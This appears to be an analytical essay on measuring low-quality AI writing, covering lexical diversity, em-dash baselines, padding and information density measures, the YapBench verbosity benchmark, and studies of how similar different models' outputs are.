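People often say that AI writing has a poor vocabulary. If so, measuring *lexical diversity*, the variety of words in a text, should help to identify slop. The simplest measure is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. This ratio falls as a text gets longer, because a writer can't avoid repeating words like "the".

The measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD), which Philip McCarthy and Scott Jarvis examined in *MTLD, vocd-D, and HD-D* (2010), is meant to reduce this problem. A program reads the text until the share of different words falls to a set level, records the number of words read, and starts again from there. MTLD is the average length of these stretches, so a higher value means a more varied vocabulary.

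Roongta and colleagues considered MTLD as a further measure but rejected it. All 18 models had a higher MTLD than the human writing in all four kinds of text, so treating low diversity as a sign of slop would have rated the human writing as sloppier than every model's. The comparison is doubtful for tweets and chat messages because they are so short, but human and model emails are of similar length. For emails, the human average was 101.5, and the models ranged from 107.3 to 149.8.

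The difference could have arisen because the human emails and blog posts were not answers to the benchmark's tasks. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, avoided this problem by giving 240 people and four ChatGPT models the same essay question, on whether broad knowledge is better than specialised knowledge. Each model answered it 30 times. The models scored higher on all six measures of diversity. Two of these scores were higher partly because the models wrote longer essays, but length does not explain the higher average share of different words in every run of 50. Half of the people were not native English speakers, but their scores did not differ significantly from those of the native speakers.

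In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for news. They gave models the headlines and first three words of New York Times articles and compared the opening paragraphs the models wrote with the originals. Newer models trained to follow instructions wrote less diverse text than both the newspaper and older models without that training. Roongta and colleagues mistakenly describe this study as having no human comparison.

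The results can differ because Gude and colleagues didn't count different words. They sorted words into detailed grammatical classes, such as proper nouns or verbs that take an object, and calculated how evenly each text used them:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of words in class *i*. With two classes used equally often, H is 0.69, and with a 90–10 split it is 0.33. A model that avoids names, dates and figures, as the newer ones tended to do, can get a low H without repeating ordinary words, and its MTLD could still be high. The comparison between old and new models is less certain, because the old ones continued the text while the new ones received instructions to write a paragraph of several sentences.

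The human writers also differed. Professional journalists wrote the New York Times paragraphs, volunteers from an online panel wrote the essays, and office workers wrote the emails. "Less diverse than human writing" means little without specifying which people and which kind of diversity. None of these measures would detect Mistral Large's main habit. The model scored about average on MTLD, since a model can use a rich vocabulary within each email and still begin every email the same way.

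### What the public vote could show

For the third check, visitors to a website saw two outputs for the same task, without the models' names, and picked the sloppier one or marked both. The site turned the votes into Elo ratings, with higher ratings for cleaner writing. If voters and SlopBench agreed, models with high slop scores would have low ratings, and the correlation between the two rankings would be close to −1. The measured correlation was −0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.41, a range that runs from moderate agreement to moderate disagreement.

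A weak correlation could mean that SlopBench measures the wrong things, or that the ratings are mostly noise. To estimate how much noise to expect, Roongta and colleagues simulated a vote in which all 18 models were equally sloppy. They kept the real number of games and share of draws, and the site's rule for updating ratings, but paired the models at random and let chance decide each result.

Under that assumption, a model's rating fell between 1,424 and 1,577 in 90% of simulations. About 16 of 18 equal models should land in that range, and 15 of the real ones did. The real ratings spanned 209 points, and roughly 13% of the simulations produced a wider span. The vote is therefore weak evidence that the models differ in slop at all, and even a perfect measure of slop could correlate poorly with these ratings.

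More votes would not help as long as the site uses its current rule. After each game, it changes a model's rating by:

32 × (result − expected result)

A win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. When two equally rated models meet, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16, however many games they have already played, so the ratings keep fluctuating instead of settling. In simulations with ten and thirty times as many votes, the typical spread among equal models stayed at about 170 points.

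The researchers instead recommend Bradley–Terry ratings, which become more precise as votes accumulate. About 4,500 comparisons, roughly three times as many as the site had, would reduce each model's standard error from 27 Elo points to 16, and 18,000 would reduce it to 8.

A sufficient test also needs more models. The margin of error for a correlation near zero is approximately:

1.96 / √(number of models − 3)

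With 18 models, the margin is about 0.51, even if the votes are flawless. A margin of 0.30 requires about 46 models, and 0.25 requires about 64. The site should also record which outputs each voter saw, which it didn't do for the older votes. A researcher could then check whether voters object to the outputs with more stock constructions, using thousands of outputs instead of 18 averages.

Such a vote would still not test how often a model repeats its openings, the measure that influences the ranking most. A voter who sees one email from each model can't know that one of them begins nearly every email the same way. People notice this only when they use the same model often or get messages from many others who do, so voters would have to see several answers to the same task from each model.

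The company's website combines the two rankings, with 40% of the weight on the vote and 15% on each of the four measures. It also rescales each measure to fit the models on the leaderboard, so adding a model can change the scores of the others. Across the 18 models, the website's ranking has a correlation of only 0.21 with the paper's. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the sloppiest model on the website but tenth in the paper.

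### Old emails and the em dash

Two of the four measures, rhythm and fixed constructions, depend on human writing from before ChatGPT. For email, Roongta and colleagues used messages by employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. For the other kinds of writing, they used blog posts, tweets from the time of the 140-character limit, and Discord messages about open-source software. No chatbot could have written texts this old, but none of the writers was doing the benchmark's tasks. A Discord message about a software bug is a poor guide to how a person would tell a manager about a delay.

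The em dash was the only construction with a large gap between models and people in all four kinds of writing. The models averaged between 0.5 and 26.7 em dashes per 1,000 words, depending on the model and the kind of text. The human rate was 0.041 in the Discord messages, 0.026 in the blog posts and zero in the emails and tweets.

Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, chose different human writing, eight published essays of criticism, journalism and technical prose. They averaged 3.23 em dashes per 1,000 words and ranged from 0.33 to 17.12. Twelve models that wrote essays on everyday topics ranged from 0 to 10.62, so even the heaviest user among them was within the human range. GPT-4o had a rate of 4.12. Under SlopBench's formula, its em-dash score would depend almost entirely on the people one compared it with:

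| Human writing used for comparison | Em dashes per 1,000 words | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 0 | 50 |
| Blog posts | 0.026 | 100 |
| Average of the eight essays | 3.23 | 14 |
| The essay with the most em dashes | 17.12 | 0 |

In the first two rows, GPT-4o scores lower against the email writers than against the bloggers, even though the email writers used fewer em dashes, because the formula gives a fixed score of 50 to any construction that people never use.

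A rate of zero may have technical causes, since most keyboards have no em dash key and some databases remove the character. Czuma (2026), in *em—ergence of the em—dash*, first looked for em dashes in PubMed, the largest collection of medical abstracts, and found none, because PubMed's software replaces such characters. Old email programs may also have removed or replaced em dashes in the Enron messages. That explanation is less convincing for the Discord messages, whose authors wrote in 2019 and 2020 and could have typed the character.

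A more recent baseline would hide part of the gap, because em dashes have become more common, at least in medical papers. Czuma counted em dashes in 69,632 papers from medRxiv, a site where medical researchers post papers before peer review. The share of discussion sections containing at least one rose from 4.23% before ChatGPT to 20.3% in 2025. Roongta and colleagues suggest reporting the em dash separately from the other constructions. A better baseline for the benchmark as a whole would come from people who did the same 112 tasks without AI.

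## Padding and information density

An email that stays within SlopBench's length limit can still waste half its words. Padding is wording that a writer could remove without loss to the reader. Compare two messages:

> It is important to note that the meeting, which took place on Tuesday, was ultimately moved to Friday.

> The Tuesday meeting moved to Friday.

If the short message serves the reader as well as the long one, 12 of the long one's 18 words are padding, or 67%. (The long message is also muddled, because a meeting that took place on Tuesday can't have moved to Friday.)

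The percentage of padding depends on the reader. Someone with only one meeting that week needs just "Meeting moved to Friday", so 78% of the long message is padding. For someone who already knows about the change, the whole message is padding. A new colleague may need more than either message contains, such as which meeting it is and where it will be held.

What counts as padding also depends on the text's purpose and its reader. *ConCISE* (Ghafari, Kol and colleagues, 2025) notes that regulatory disclosures in finance can look redundant and still be essential. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) cites research on the *expertise-reversal effect*, in which instruction that helps novices becomes redundant or even counterproductive for people who know the subject. A program can't determine from the text alone who will read it or why, so the usual measures capture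 something else, such as how predictable the words are.

### Predictable words

*Surprisal* is how unexpected a word is to a language model given the words before it:

s(wₙ) = −log₂ p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The less probable a word is given the words before it, the higher its surprisal. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has 10 bits. Mean surprisal is a natural measure of a text's information density because padding is often predictable. After "It is important to", for example, a language model gives "note" a high probability, so that word adds little information and lowers the mean.

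Average surprisal per word is a poor measure of information density because unpredictable words raise it even when they tell the reader nothing. Suppose a program picks words from a 50,000-word dictionary, each with equal probability. A model with the correct probabilities would assign each word 1/50,000, a surprisal of 15.6 bits. No model can average less, and one trained on normal English will average more. If ordinary prose averages 5 bits per word, the random words appear at least three times as informative, although a reader learns nothing from them. The same problem occurs with real sentences. "The assembly migrated to Friday" uses less predictable words than "The meeting moved to Friday" but gives the reader no more information, and "The meeting moved to Neptune" has a high surprisal because it is absurd.

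File compression gives a related measure, since predictable text shrinks more. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) reports that generated texts compress more than human texts of similar length and become more compressible as they get longer, while human texts don't. The difference may reflect padding, but a technical manual that always uses the same name for the same part also compresses well.

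Spacing matters as well as the average. The *uniform information density hypothesis* is that people prefer language in which information is spread evenly. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis*, derive it from a formula for the effort of reading *N* words:

effort ∝ Σ s(wₙ)ᵏ + cN, with k > 1 and c > 0

Because *k* is above 1, a word with twice the surprisal takes more than twice the effort. The term *cN* adds a cost for every word, however predictable. Suppose *k* is 2, *c* is 25, and a writer spreads 60 bits evenly over a message:

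| Words | Bits per word | Effort from surprisal | Effort from length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 600 | 150 | 750 |
| 12 | 5 | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| 20 | 3 | 180 | 500 | 680 |

The 12-word version takes the least effort to read. If this model of reading is right, padding a text or compressing it too much can make it harder to read.

Meister and colleagues compared several versions of the hypothesis with English reading times and with ratings of how acceptable sentences are. The ratings supported the hypothesis more clearly than the reading times, which were consistent with *k* slightly above 1 but also with *k* equal to 1, in which case even spacing has no advantage. They didn't ask anyone about padding, and evenness alone can't detect it, because a text with 3 bits in every word is as uniform as one with 9.

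Researchers can disagree about whether high or low entropy indicates padding. *Measuring AI “Slop” in Text* uses the average entropy of GPT-2's predictions, which is the expected surprisal of the next word, and treats a higher average as a sign of lower density. Meister and colleagues reason that less predictable words convey more information, which implies that a higher average should indicate higher density.

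### Counting verbs as ideas

*Propositional idea density* is the number of propositions in a text divided by the number of words. A proposition is roughly one assertion that could be true or false separately from the others. "The old gray mare has a very large nose" contains five: the mare has a nose, she is old, she is gray, the nose is large, and it is very large. *Automatic measurement of propositional idea density from part-of-speech tagging* (Brown, Snodgrass and colleagues, 2008) describes CPIDR, a program that automates the count. It counts every verb, adjective, adverb, preposition and conjunction, and a few other kinds of word, then applies rules to correct the total.

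A rough count of this kind gives the padded message about the meeting a density of 0.4 to 0.5 and the short one 0.33. The rules that Brown and colleagues describe give the padded message nine propositions:

| Words | Propositions | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| It is important | 1 | "Is" doesn't count before an adjective |
| to note | 1 | "To" and a verb count as one |
| that | 1 | Conjunctions count |
| the meeting | 0 | Articles and common nouns don't count |
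| which took place | 2 | Relative pronouns and verbs count |
| on Tuesday | 1 | Prepositions count |
| was ultimately moved | 2 | "Was" merges with "moved", and adverbs count |
| to Friday | 1 | "To" before a noun counts |

The padded message has nine propositions in 18 words, a density of 0.50. The short message has two, "moved" and "to", in six words, a density of 0.33. The article doesn't spell out all 37 of the program's rules, so "that" and "which" may not count as propositions, but even without them the padded message would score 0.39.

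The padded message scores higher because its extra words are mostly of the kinds that the program counts. The phrase "It is important to note that" has three propositions in six words, the same density as the rest of the message, so deleting it would leave the score at 0.50. In the short message, the original day, "Tuesday", is a noun placed before another noun. The *CPIDR 5.1 User Manual* (Covington, 2012) explains that the program tends not to count such nouns. If "Tuesday" did count, both messages would score 0.50.

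Brown and colleagues tested CPIDR on transcripts of 80 people's memories of 9/11. Its proposition counts correlated at 0.97 with counts that two human raters had agreed on, while counts by raters working separately correlated at 0.82 with one another. This shows that the program counts propositions much as trained people do, but not that readers find texts with fewer propositions per word padded. The 0.97 correlation is also between total counts, which rise with transcript length, so it could be high even if the densities matched less well.

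Some variants of idea density try to exclude repetition from the count. The Python library *ideadensity* includes one that counts each distinct grammatical link between words only once. Repeating a sentence word for word would then lower the density, but repeating the idea in new words might not.

### Readability and claims

Readability formulas use the length of words and sentences. For example, the Flesch–Kincaid formula for the American school grade a reader needs is:

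grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The padded message gets a grade level of 8.5 and the short one 4.5, but only because the padded message has a longer sentence. Another padded version reads, "There is a meeting. It was on Tuesday. It has moved. It is now on Friday. Please take note of this." It has 21 words, more than the first padded message, but a grade level of −0.5. A writer can pad a text freely and still lower its grade level by using short words and short sentences.

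Counting distinct claims comes closer to the meaning of padding:

claims per 100 words = 100 × distinct claims / words

Suppose both messages make two claims, that the meeting was due on Tuesday and that it is now on Friday. The padded message then has 11 claims per 100 words and the short one has 33. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) applies this kind of count to conversations about recipes, counting "nuggets" of information. Terse, efficiency-minded users got the densest replies and users who sought engagement got the least dense, so the density of a model's replies depends partly on how people write to it.

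Deciding what counts as a distinct claim is difficult. A strict rater might count "this is important" as a third claim in the padded message. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) avoids the decision by assuming that identical word sequences express the same claim and different sequences express different ones. From this, it argues that people express more ideas than models within the same word limit, because people's phrasing varies more. But this assumption counts one point rephrased five ways as five points.

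A claim can also be distinct and true but useless to the reader. Someone who asks for the largest planet in the solar system may not want Jupiter's diameter, mass and composition. Those facts raise the number of claims per 100 words, but for that reader they are padding.

### Excess length in chatbot answers

Another approach is to compare an answer with the shortest one that would do. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, used it to build YapBench, a benchmark of 304 prompts that need only a very short response:

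- 60 are empty or unclear, such as a row of dots or "help", and call for a brief acknowledgment or a request for clarification.
- 126 ask for a single fact, such as the author of *1984*.
- 118 ask for one line of code or a computer command.

For each prompt, the researchers wrote an answer and cut it until removing anything more would make it wrong or unclear. They rewrote or dropped prompts when reviewers kept disagreeing about the shortest sufficient answer. If that answer has *B* characters and a model's answer has *L*, the score is:

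YapScore = max(0, L − B)

If a prompt asks for the command that counts the lines in a file, the shortest answer is "wc -l file.txt", which has 14 characters. An example answer that adds an explanation has 173 characters, so its score is the difference, 159. The YapIndex is the average of the median scores for the three kinds of prompt. The character counts exclude formatting marks and any hidden reasoning.

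The test covered 76 models and variants, and the models and prices date from around the end of 2025. The table shows nine of the 76, with the median number of excess characters for each kind of prompt.

| Model | Rank | YapIndex | Unclear | Facts | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 23 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GLM-4.7 | 4 | 66 | 138.5 | 58.5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 87 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |
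| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 97 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 14 | 101 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 21 | 167 | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30 | 226 | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 62 | 426 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 |
| GLM-4.5 | 76 | 1,427 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

An index of 87 means about one short sentence too many, while 1,427 means well over 200 extra words. The models' ranking depends heavily on the kind of prompt. GPT-5 had the least excess text of any model on factual questions but wrote far more than necessary when the prompt was unclear. Given only the number 42, Gemini 3 Flash wrote about molybdenum, rainbows and the baseball player Jackie Robinson before it asked what the user wanted.

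GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, ranked as the most concise, so newer models are not automatically more concise. Borisov and colleagues also report that excess length rises slightly with release date, but the correlation across 57 models is only 0.21, which is compatible with no trend. GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.7, both from Z.ai, are at opposite ends of the ranking, which suggests that developers can change a model's verbosity considerably from one version to the next.

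YapBench has no penalty for answers that are too short or wrong. If asked for the capital of Australia, a model that answered "Sydney" would get a perfect score, because "Sydney" has fewer characters than "Canberra". Borisov and colleagues didn't check correctness because they considered the questions trivial for these models. That is reasonable for comparing existing models, but a developer who trained a model to lower its YapScore would need to check correctness too. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) includes a scoring guide that uses the phrase "empty, not concise" for a short response that says little.

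Using the median prevents a few runaway replies from dominating a model's score, as they did in SlopBench, but a model could ramble on almost half the prompts and still get a low median. The researchers also set the standard for a sufficient answer themselves, without asking outside readers whether the extra text bothered them.

### Longer questions and uncertain models

Finding the shortest sufficient answer is much harder when a question needs several paragraphs. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) compares models' answers to legal questions with expert answers that average 536 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers averaged about 2,320 words. Much of the models' extra length came from headings, background and explanations of undisputed legal points. A law student may need this material even if a lawyer may find it redundant.

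Models that wrote longer answers tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. Length probably wasn't the cause, since GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy with only about 990 words. Still, a filter that preferred shorter answers would tend to select less accurate models.

In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) introduced the term *verbosity compensation* for a model's tendency to use more words than necessary when it is uncertain. They identified five types and found the behavior in all 14 models they tested. According to Borisov and colleagues' summary, it occurred in about half of GPT-4's answers on some tasks, even when the instructions asked for concise answers, and the verbose answers were often less accurate.

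These findings can both be true. The legal correlation is across different models, and a more capable model may both write more and be more accurate. Zhang and colleagues compared verbose and concise answers from the same model, where extra words can be a sign of uncertainty. Uncertainty can't explain all padding, because many current models add a paragraph when asked which planet is the largest, and few of them are uncertain about the answer. Reward models' tendency to score longer answers higher may be another cause.

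### Few tests against readers

Very few studies compare a density measure with readers' judgments of padding. *Measuring AI “Slop” in Text* includes surprisal and idea density among its measures, but uses them to predict the overall slop verdict, not the copy-editors' separate labels for low density.

Ghafari and colleagues ran a more direct test with ConCISE, a measure that uses a language model to shorten an answer in three ways: summarising it in new words, selecting its most relevant sentences, and deleting every non-essential word. The score is the average length of the three versions as a share of the original. (The printed definitions give the share removed instead, but then the correlations with conciseness would be negative.) A concise answer can't shrink much, so it scores close to 1.

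Three people rated the conciseness of answers to questions based on 50 Wikipedia pages, from 1 (very verbose) to 5 (very concise), and compared answers in pairs.

| Method | Rank correlation with ratings | Agreement on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ConCISE with GPT-4o | 0.63 | 90% |
| ConCISE with Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 94% |
| ConCISE with Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 94% |
| ConCISE with Mistral Large 2 | 0.47 | 94% |
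| Asking a GPT model directly | −0.11 | 39% |

Asking a model to shorten a text predicted people's judgments of concision much better than asking it how concise the text was. But the test was easy because Ghafari and colleagues had GPT-4o write the verbose answers, with instructions to add filler and repetition, add no facts, and make each answer notably longer. A program that always picked the answer with fewer words might have agreed with people just as often, but the researchers don't report that comparison. Real padding is harder to identify because it is mixed with facts that some readers want.

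Readers may also mind verbosity less than its critics expect. *When LLMs Over-Answer* (2026) compares models' answers to questions about chip-design code with the human answers the askers had accepted. It classes 69.1% of the models' answers as verbose, against 5.8% of the accepted ones. Yet the models' answers won on readability for 58.3% of the questions, and the accepted answers for 35.1%. Extra explanation and formatting may make an answer easier to follow even when much of it is unnecessary.

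User behaviour is another kind of evidence. Wang and colleagues searched over 84,000 real conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini about money and health for signs of difficulty, such as users repeating a request. Neither length nor readability had a fixed relationship with these signs. Short replies with a more varied vocabulary were associated with fewer repeated requests, but this association weakened as replies got longer. Padding can leave no such signs, because a person who skims past three useless paragraphs and finds the answer has no reason to ask again.

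### When text becomes too dense

Some recent models write too densely. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) looked for constructions that earlier research had linked with difficult reading. All nine leading or near-leading models they tested used rare word combinations more often than people did, as well as subjects that can't literally perform the action, as in "this asymmetry bites". The models also turned nouns into verbs, as in "calendar it". Such phrases save words and tend to have high surprisal, so several density measures would count them as improvements.

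Clark and colleagues suspect that training for mathematics, coding and reasoning encourages this style, because it rewards correct results regardless of how easy the wording is to follow. As a test, they trained a language model with a penalty for length. It learned to choose shorter constructions even where people would normally use longer ones, and the preference spread to constructions outside the training. Penalizing every extra word can therefore remove both padding and words that readers need, such as the "that" in "the house that the contractors built".

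## Blandness as similarity between outputs

A bland text can look fine until one reads others like it. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes three stories that a model wrote from the opening words "Without a goodbye". All three continue "Elara vanished. Her side of the bed was cold", and in all three she has left a man called Liam. Each opening is competent, and someone who reads only one can't tell that the next person who asks will get nearly the same story. A measure that scores texts one at a time can't detect the similarity either.

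Researchers therefore compare many answers to the same request. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) distinguishes similarity between one model's answers, between different models' answers, and between texts that people write with a model's help. Someone who wants ten different slogans can switch models if one model repeats itself, but switching won't help if every model suggests the same slogans. A teacher reading 30 essays may find them so similar that all she notices is that the students used the same assistant.

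### Repeated words and repeated grammar

The simplest approach is to look for word sequences that recur across texts. (Variety of vocabulary within a text, on which the models in SlopBench scored higher than people, is a separate matter.) *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) describes a self-repetition score for each text:

score = log(N₁ + N₂ + … + N_k + 1)

Here *k* is the number of four-word sequences in the text, and Nᵢ is the number of other texts that contain sequence *i*. If three of an email's sequences appear in 10, 5 and 4 other emails, and the rest appear in none, the score is ln 20, or about 3.0. The collection's score is the average over all its texts.

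The *compression ratio* measures much the same thing and is faster to compute. A researcher joins all the outputs into one file, compresses it with a program such as gzip, and divides the original size by the compressed size. Gzip replaces a repeated string with a short reference to its earlier occurrence, so a repetitive collection has a high ratio. Some researchers invert the ratio, which makes results easy to misread. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) divides the compressed size by the original, and reports 0.587 for machine text and 0.541 for human text. The machine text in that sample was therefore less repetitive than the human text, whereas *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* reports the opposite.

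Length badly distorts these measures. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* reports a compression ratio of 2.62 for full news articles, which averaged 452 words, and 2.37 for their first three sentences, though journalists wrote both. A higher ratio indicates more repetition, so the full articles also scored as more repetitive than the summaries from five of the six models. When all the summaries were cut to the same length, the models' summaries scored as more repetitive than the human ones.

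Texts can also repeat their grammar while changing the words. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) label every word with its part of speech and call the 100 most common sequences of labels in a collection *syntactic templates*. For example, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share only the word "a", but both follow the sequence determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, determiner, adjective, noun.

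When models summarised film reviews, an average of 95% of their outputs contained at least one six-word template, compared with 38% of the human texts. Much of that gap comes from length, since a longer text has more chances to contain a template. GPT-4o's film summaries had almost as many templates per word as the human summaries (0.041 and 0.040). For news, the models' summaries still had more templates per word (0.024 to 0.042) than the human ones (0.013).

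A high template count isn't always a fault. Medical reviews follow a formula, which helps doctors find the result. 83% of human-written summaries of medical evidence contained a template, close to the models' average of 88%.

### The same idea in different words

Counting words or grammatical patterns can't reveal that two texts express the same idea differently. For that, researchers use *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a trained model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compare two embeddings *x* and *y* by cosine similarity:

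cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and texts on unrelated subjects usually score near 0.

Take three metaphors:

- **River:** "Time is a river that carries us all away."
- **Current:** "We drift along on the current of the years."
- **Thief:** "Time is a thief that robs us all blind."

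Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but suppose these are (0.8, 0.6) for the river, (0.6, 0.8) for the current and (1, 0) for the thief. Each vector has length 1, so the cosine between any two is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers.

| Pair | Shared words, out of all distinct words | Word overlap | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| River and current | 0 of 17 | 0 | 0.96 |
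| River and thief | 6 of 12 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Current and thief | 0 of 17 | 0 | 0.60 |

The "river" and "current" sentences are paraphrases with no words in common, so only their embeddings show the similarity. Word overlap is higher between the "river" and "thief" sentences, which make different comparisons in the same sentence structure. That pair still has a cosine similarity of 0.80, because both sentences are one-line metaphors about time. A high cosine similarity can therefore mean that two answers share an idea, or only that they answer the same request.

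### Twenty-five models and a hundred requests

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of this kind. It collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as one for a motto for a self-help page. It then had each of 25 models answer 100 of these requests 50 times each, with sampling settings that allowed plenty of randomness.

For 79% of the combinations of a model and a request, the average similarity among the 50 answers was above 0.8. Answers by different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from different companies, both described a range of iPhone cases with phrases such as "sleek, without compromising". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word. The researchers also tried min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety,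 at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more probable. The similarity was still above 0.8 for 61.2% of pairs of answers.

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues report similarities of 0.1 to 0.2 between answers to different requests. They note that this isn't a matched baseline, and it is a very low one, since a motto and a recipe would differ even if neither were original.

### How similar different ideas look

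Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for a fairer baseline in Jiang and colleagues' own data by taking pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, like the river and the thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas, and 20% to 32% were above 0.8. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request. But pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains.

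Counting ideas gives stronger evidence than cosine similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues had 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write 750 metaphors about time, and a language model identified what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, compared with 90.2% for 43 of the older models. Jiang and colleagues had described two visible groups of metaphors, the river and the weaver, but weaving appeared in only 3.3% of the older models' answers.

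Newer models thus still favour the river as a metaphor for time, and across 12 topics their answers had an average within-model similarity of 0.805. But answers about time were among the least varied, and the river is an ancient metaphor, so people might choose it often too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to check this by collecting answers from online workers, but abandoned the comparison because they suspected that most of the submissions were machine-written.

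*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compares human answers from a public, volunteer-made collection with answers from 23 models with downloadable weights, using 390 requests in 13 languages.

| Answers compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same model, sampled 50 times | 0.857 |
| Different models | 0.750 |
| Different people, about three per request | 0.657 |

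The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, whose similarity scores differ by 0.093. The gap of 0.200 between one model and several people measures how much more alike answers are when everyone consults the same chatbot. It doesn't show that a model repeats itself more than a person would, since no person answered the same question 50 times. The models' answers were also four times as long as people's. Cutting all the answers to 500 characters hardly changed the larger gap when the researchers measured it by overlap of short character sequences or with a second embedding model, but they report no such check for the smaller gap.

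Models may also be growing more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, pairing models that different companies released around the same time. The models' average similarity rose from about 0.50 to over 0.60 when they were asked for unusual uses of objects such as a shoe, but only from about 0.66 to just under 0.68 on Jiang and colleagues' requests. The researchers embedded each list of uses as a single text, so part of the larger rise could come from lists becoming more alike in format.

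### Judges and answers that divide people

If several answers are equally good, a reward model should score them about equally. To test this, Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers from 1 to 5. They also collected 25 comparisons for each of 500 pairs of answers, which brought the total to 31,250 labels. They then correlated the average human ratings with scores from 56 language models (based on how predictable the answer was to each model), six reward models and four LLM judges.

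The correlations were substantially lower for answers that people had rated similarly and for those on which raters disagreed most. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these systems apply a single standard of quality and handle differences in taste badly.

Part of the fall occurs because correlation drops when ratings vary less, even if the judge's errors stay the same size. Suppose a judge's score is the average human rating plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 1/√(1 + 0.25), or about 0.89. If their standard deviation is only 0.3, the correlation is 0.3/√(0.09 + 0.25), or about 0.51. Disagreement among raters also makes the average of 25 ratings less precise, and the smallest group of disputed answers contained only 15. Comparing the size of the judges' errors would be a better test than comparing correlations.

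The concern about training doesn't depend on that result. When people like two answers equally, even a slight but consistent preference in the reward model will push the trained model towards one of them. Adding models from other companies as judges may not help much, because in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), models agreed with one another several times more than they agreed with readers about what stood out in a text.

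### A preference for the familiar

Zhang and colleagues argue that the reward model learns such a preference from people. According to their hypothesis of *typicality bias*, raters favour text that is familiar and easy to process, even when it is no better. They write the reward for an answer *y* as:

reward(y) = quality(y) + α log p(y) + noise

Here p(y) is the probability that the base model, before any training to follow instructions, gives the answer. A positive α means that raters reward predictable text for its own sake. Training then changes the probabilities of equally good answers in proportion to:

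p(y)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

The setting β controls how strongly training holds the model near the base model. Suppose the base model compares time to a river in 60% of its metaphors, to a thief in 30% and to a glacier in 10%, and that people like all three equally. With γ at 2, the shares become 78%, 20% and 2%. With γ at 5, the river's share is 97%. If β is small, a mild preference among raters can nearly eliminate the alternatives.

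The estimate of α comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more predictable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model's probabilities and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another's.

This is good evidence that raters prefer predictable answers, but not that predictability is the reason. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organisation, and the clearer one may also be more predictable. The estimate uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so one can't insert 0.57 into the formula to calculate how much variety a model will lose.

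Nor can typicality bias be the only cause, because models lose much of their variety before developers train them on preferences. Zhang and colleagues measured diversity as 1 minus the average cosine similarity. They had one model, Tulu 3 70B, continue poems at successive stages of its general training:

| Stage of training | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Base model | 45.4% |
| After training on example answers | 20.8% |
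| After training on preferences | 10.8% |

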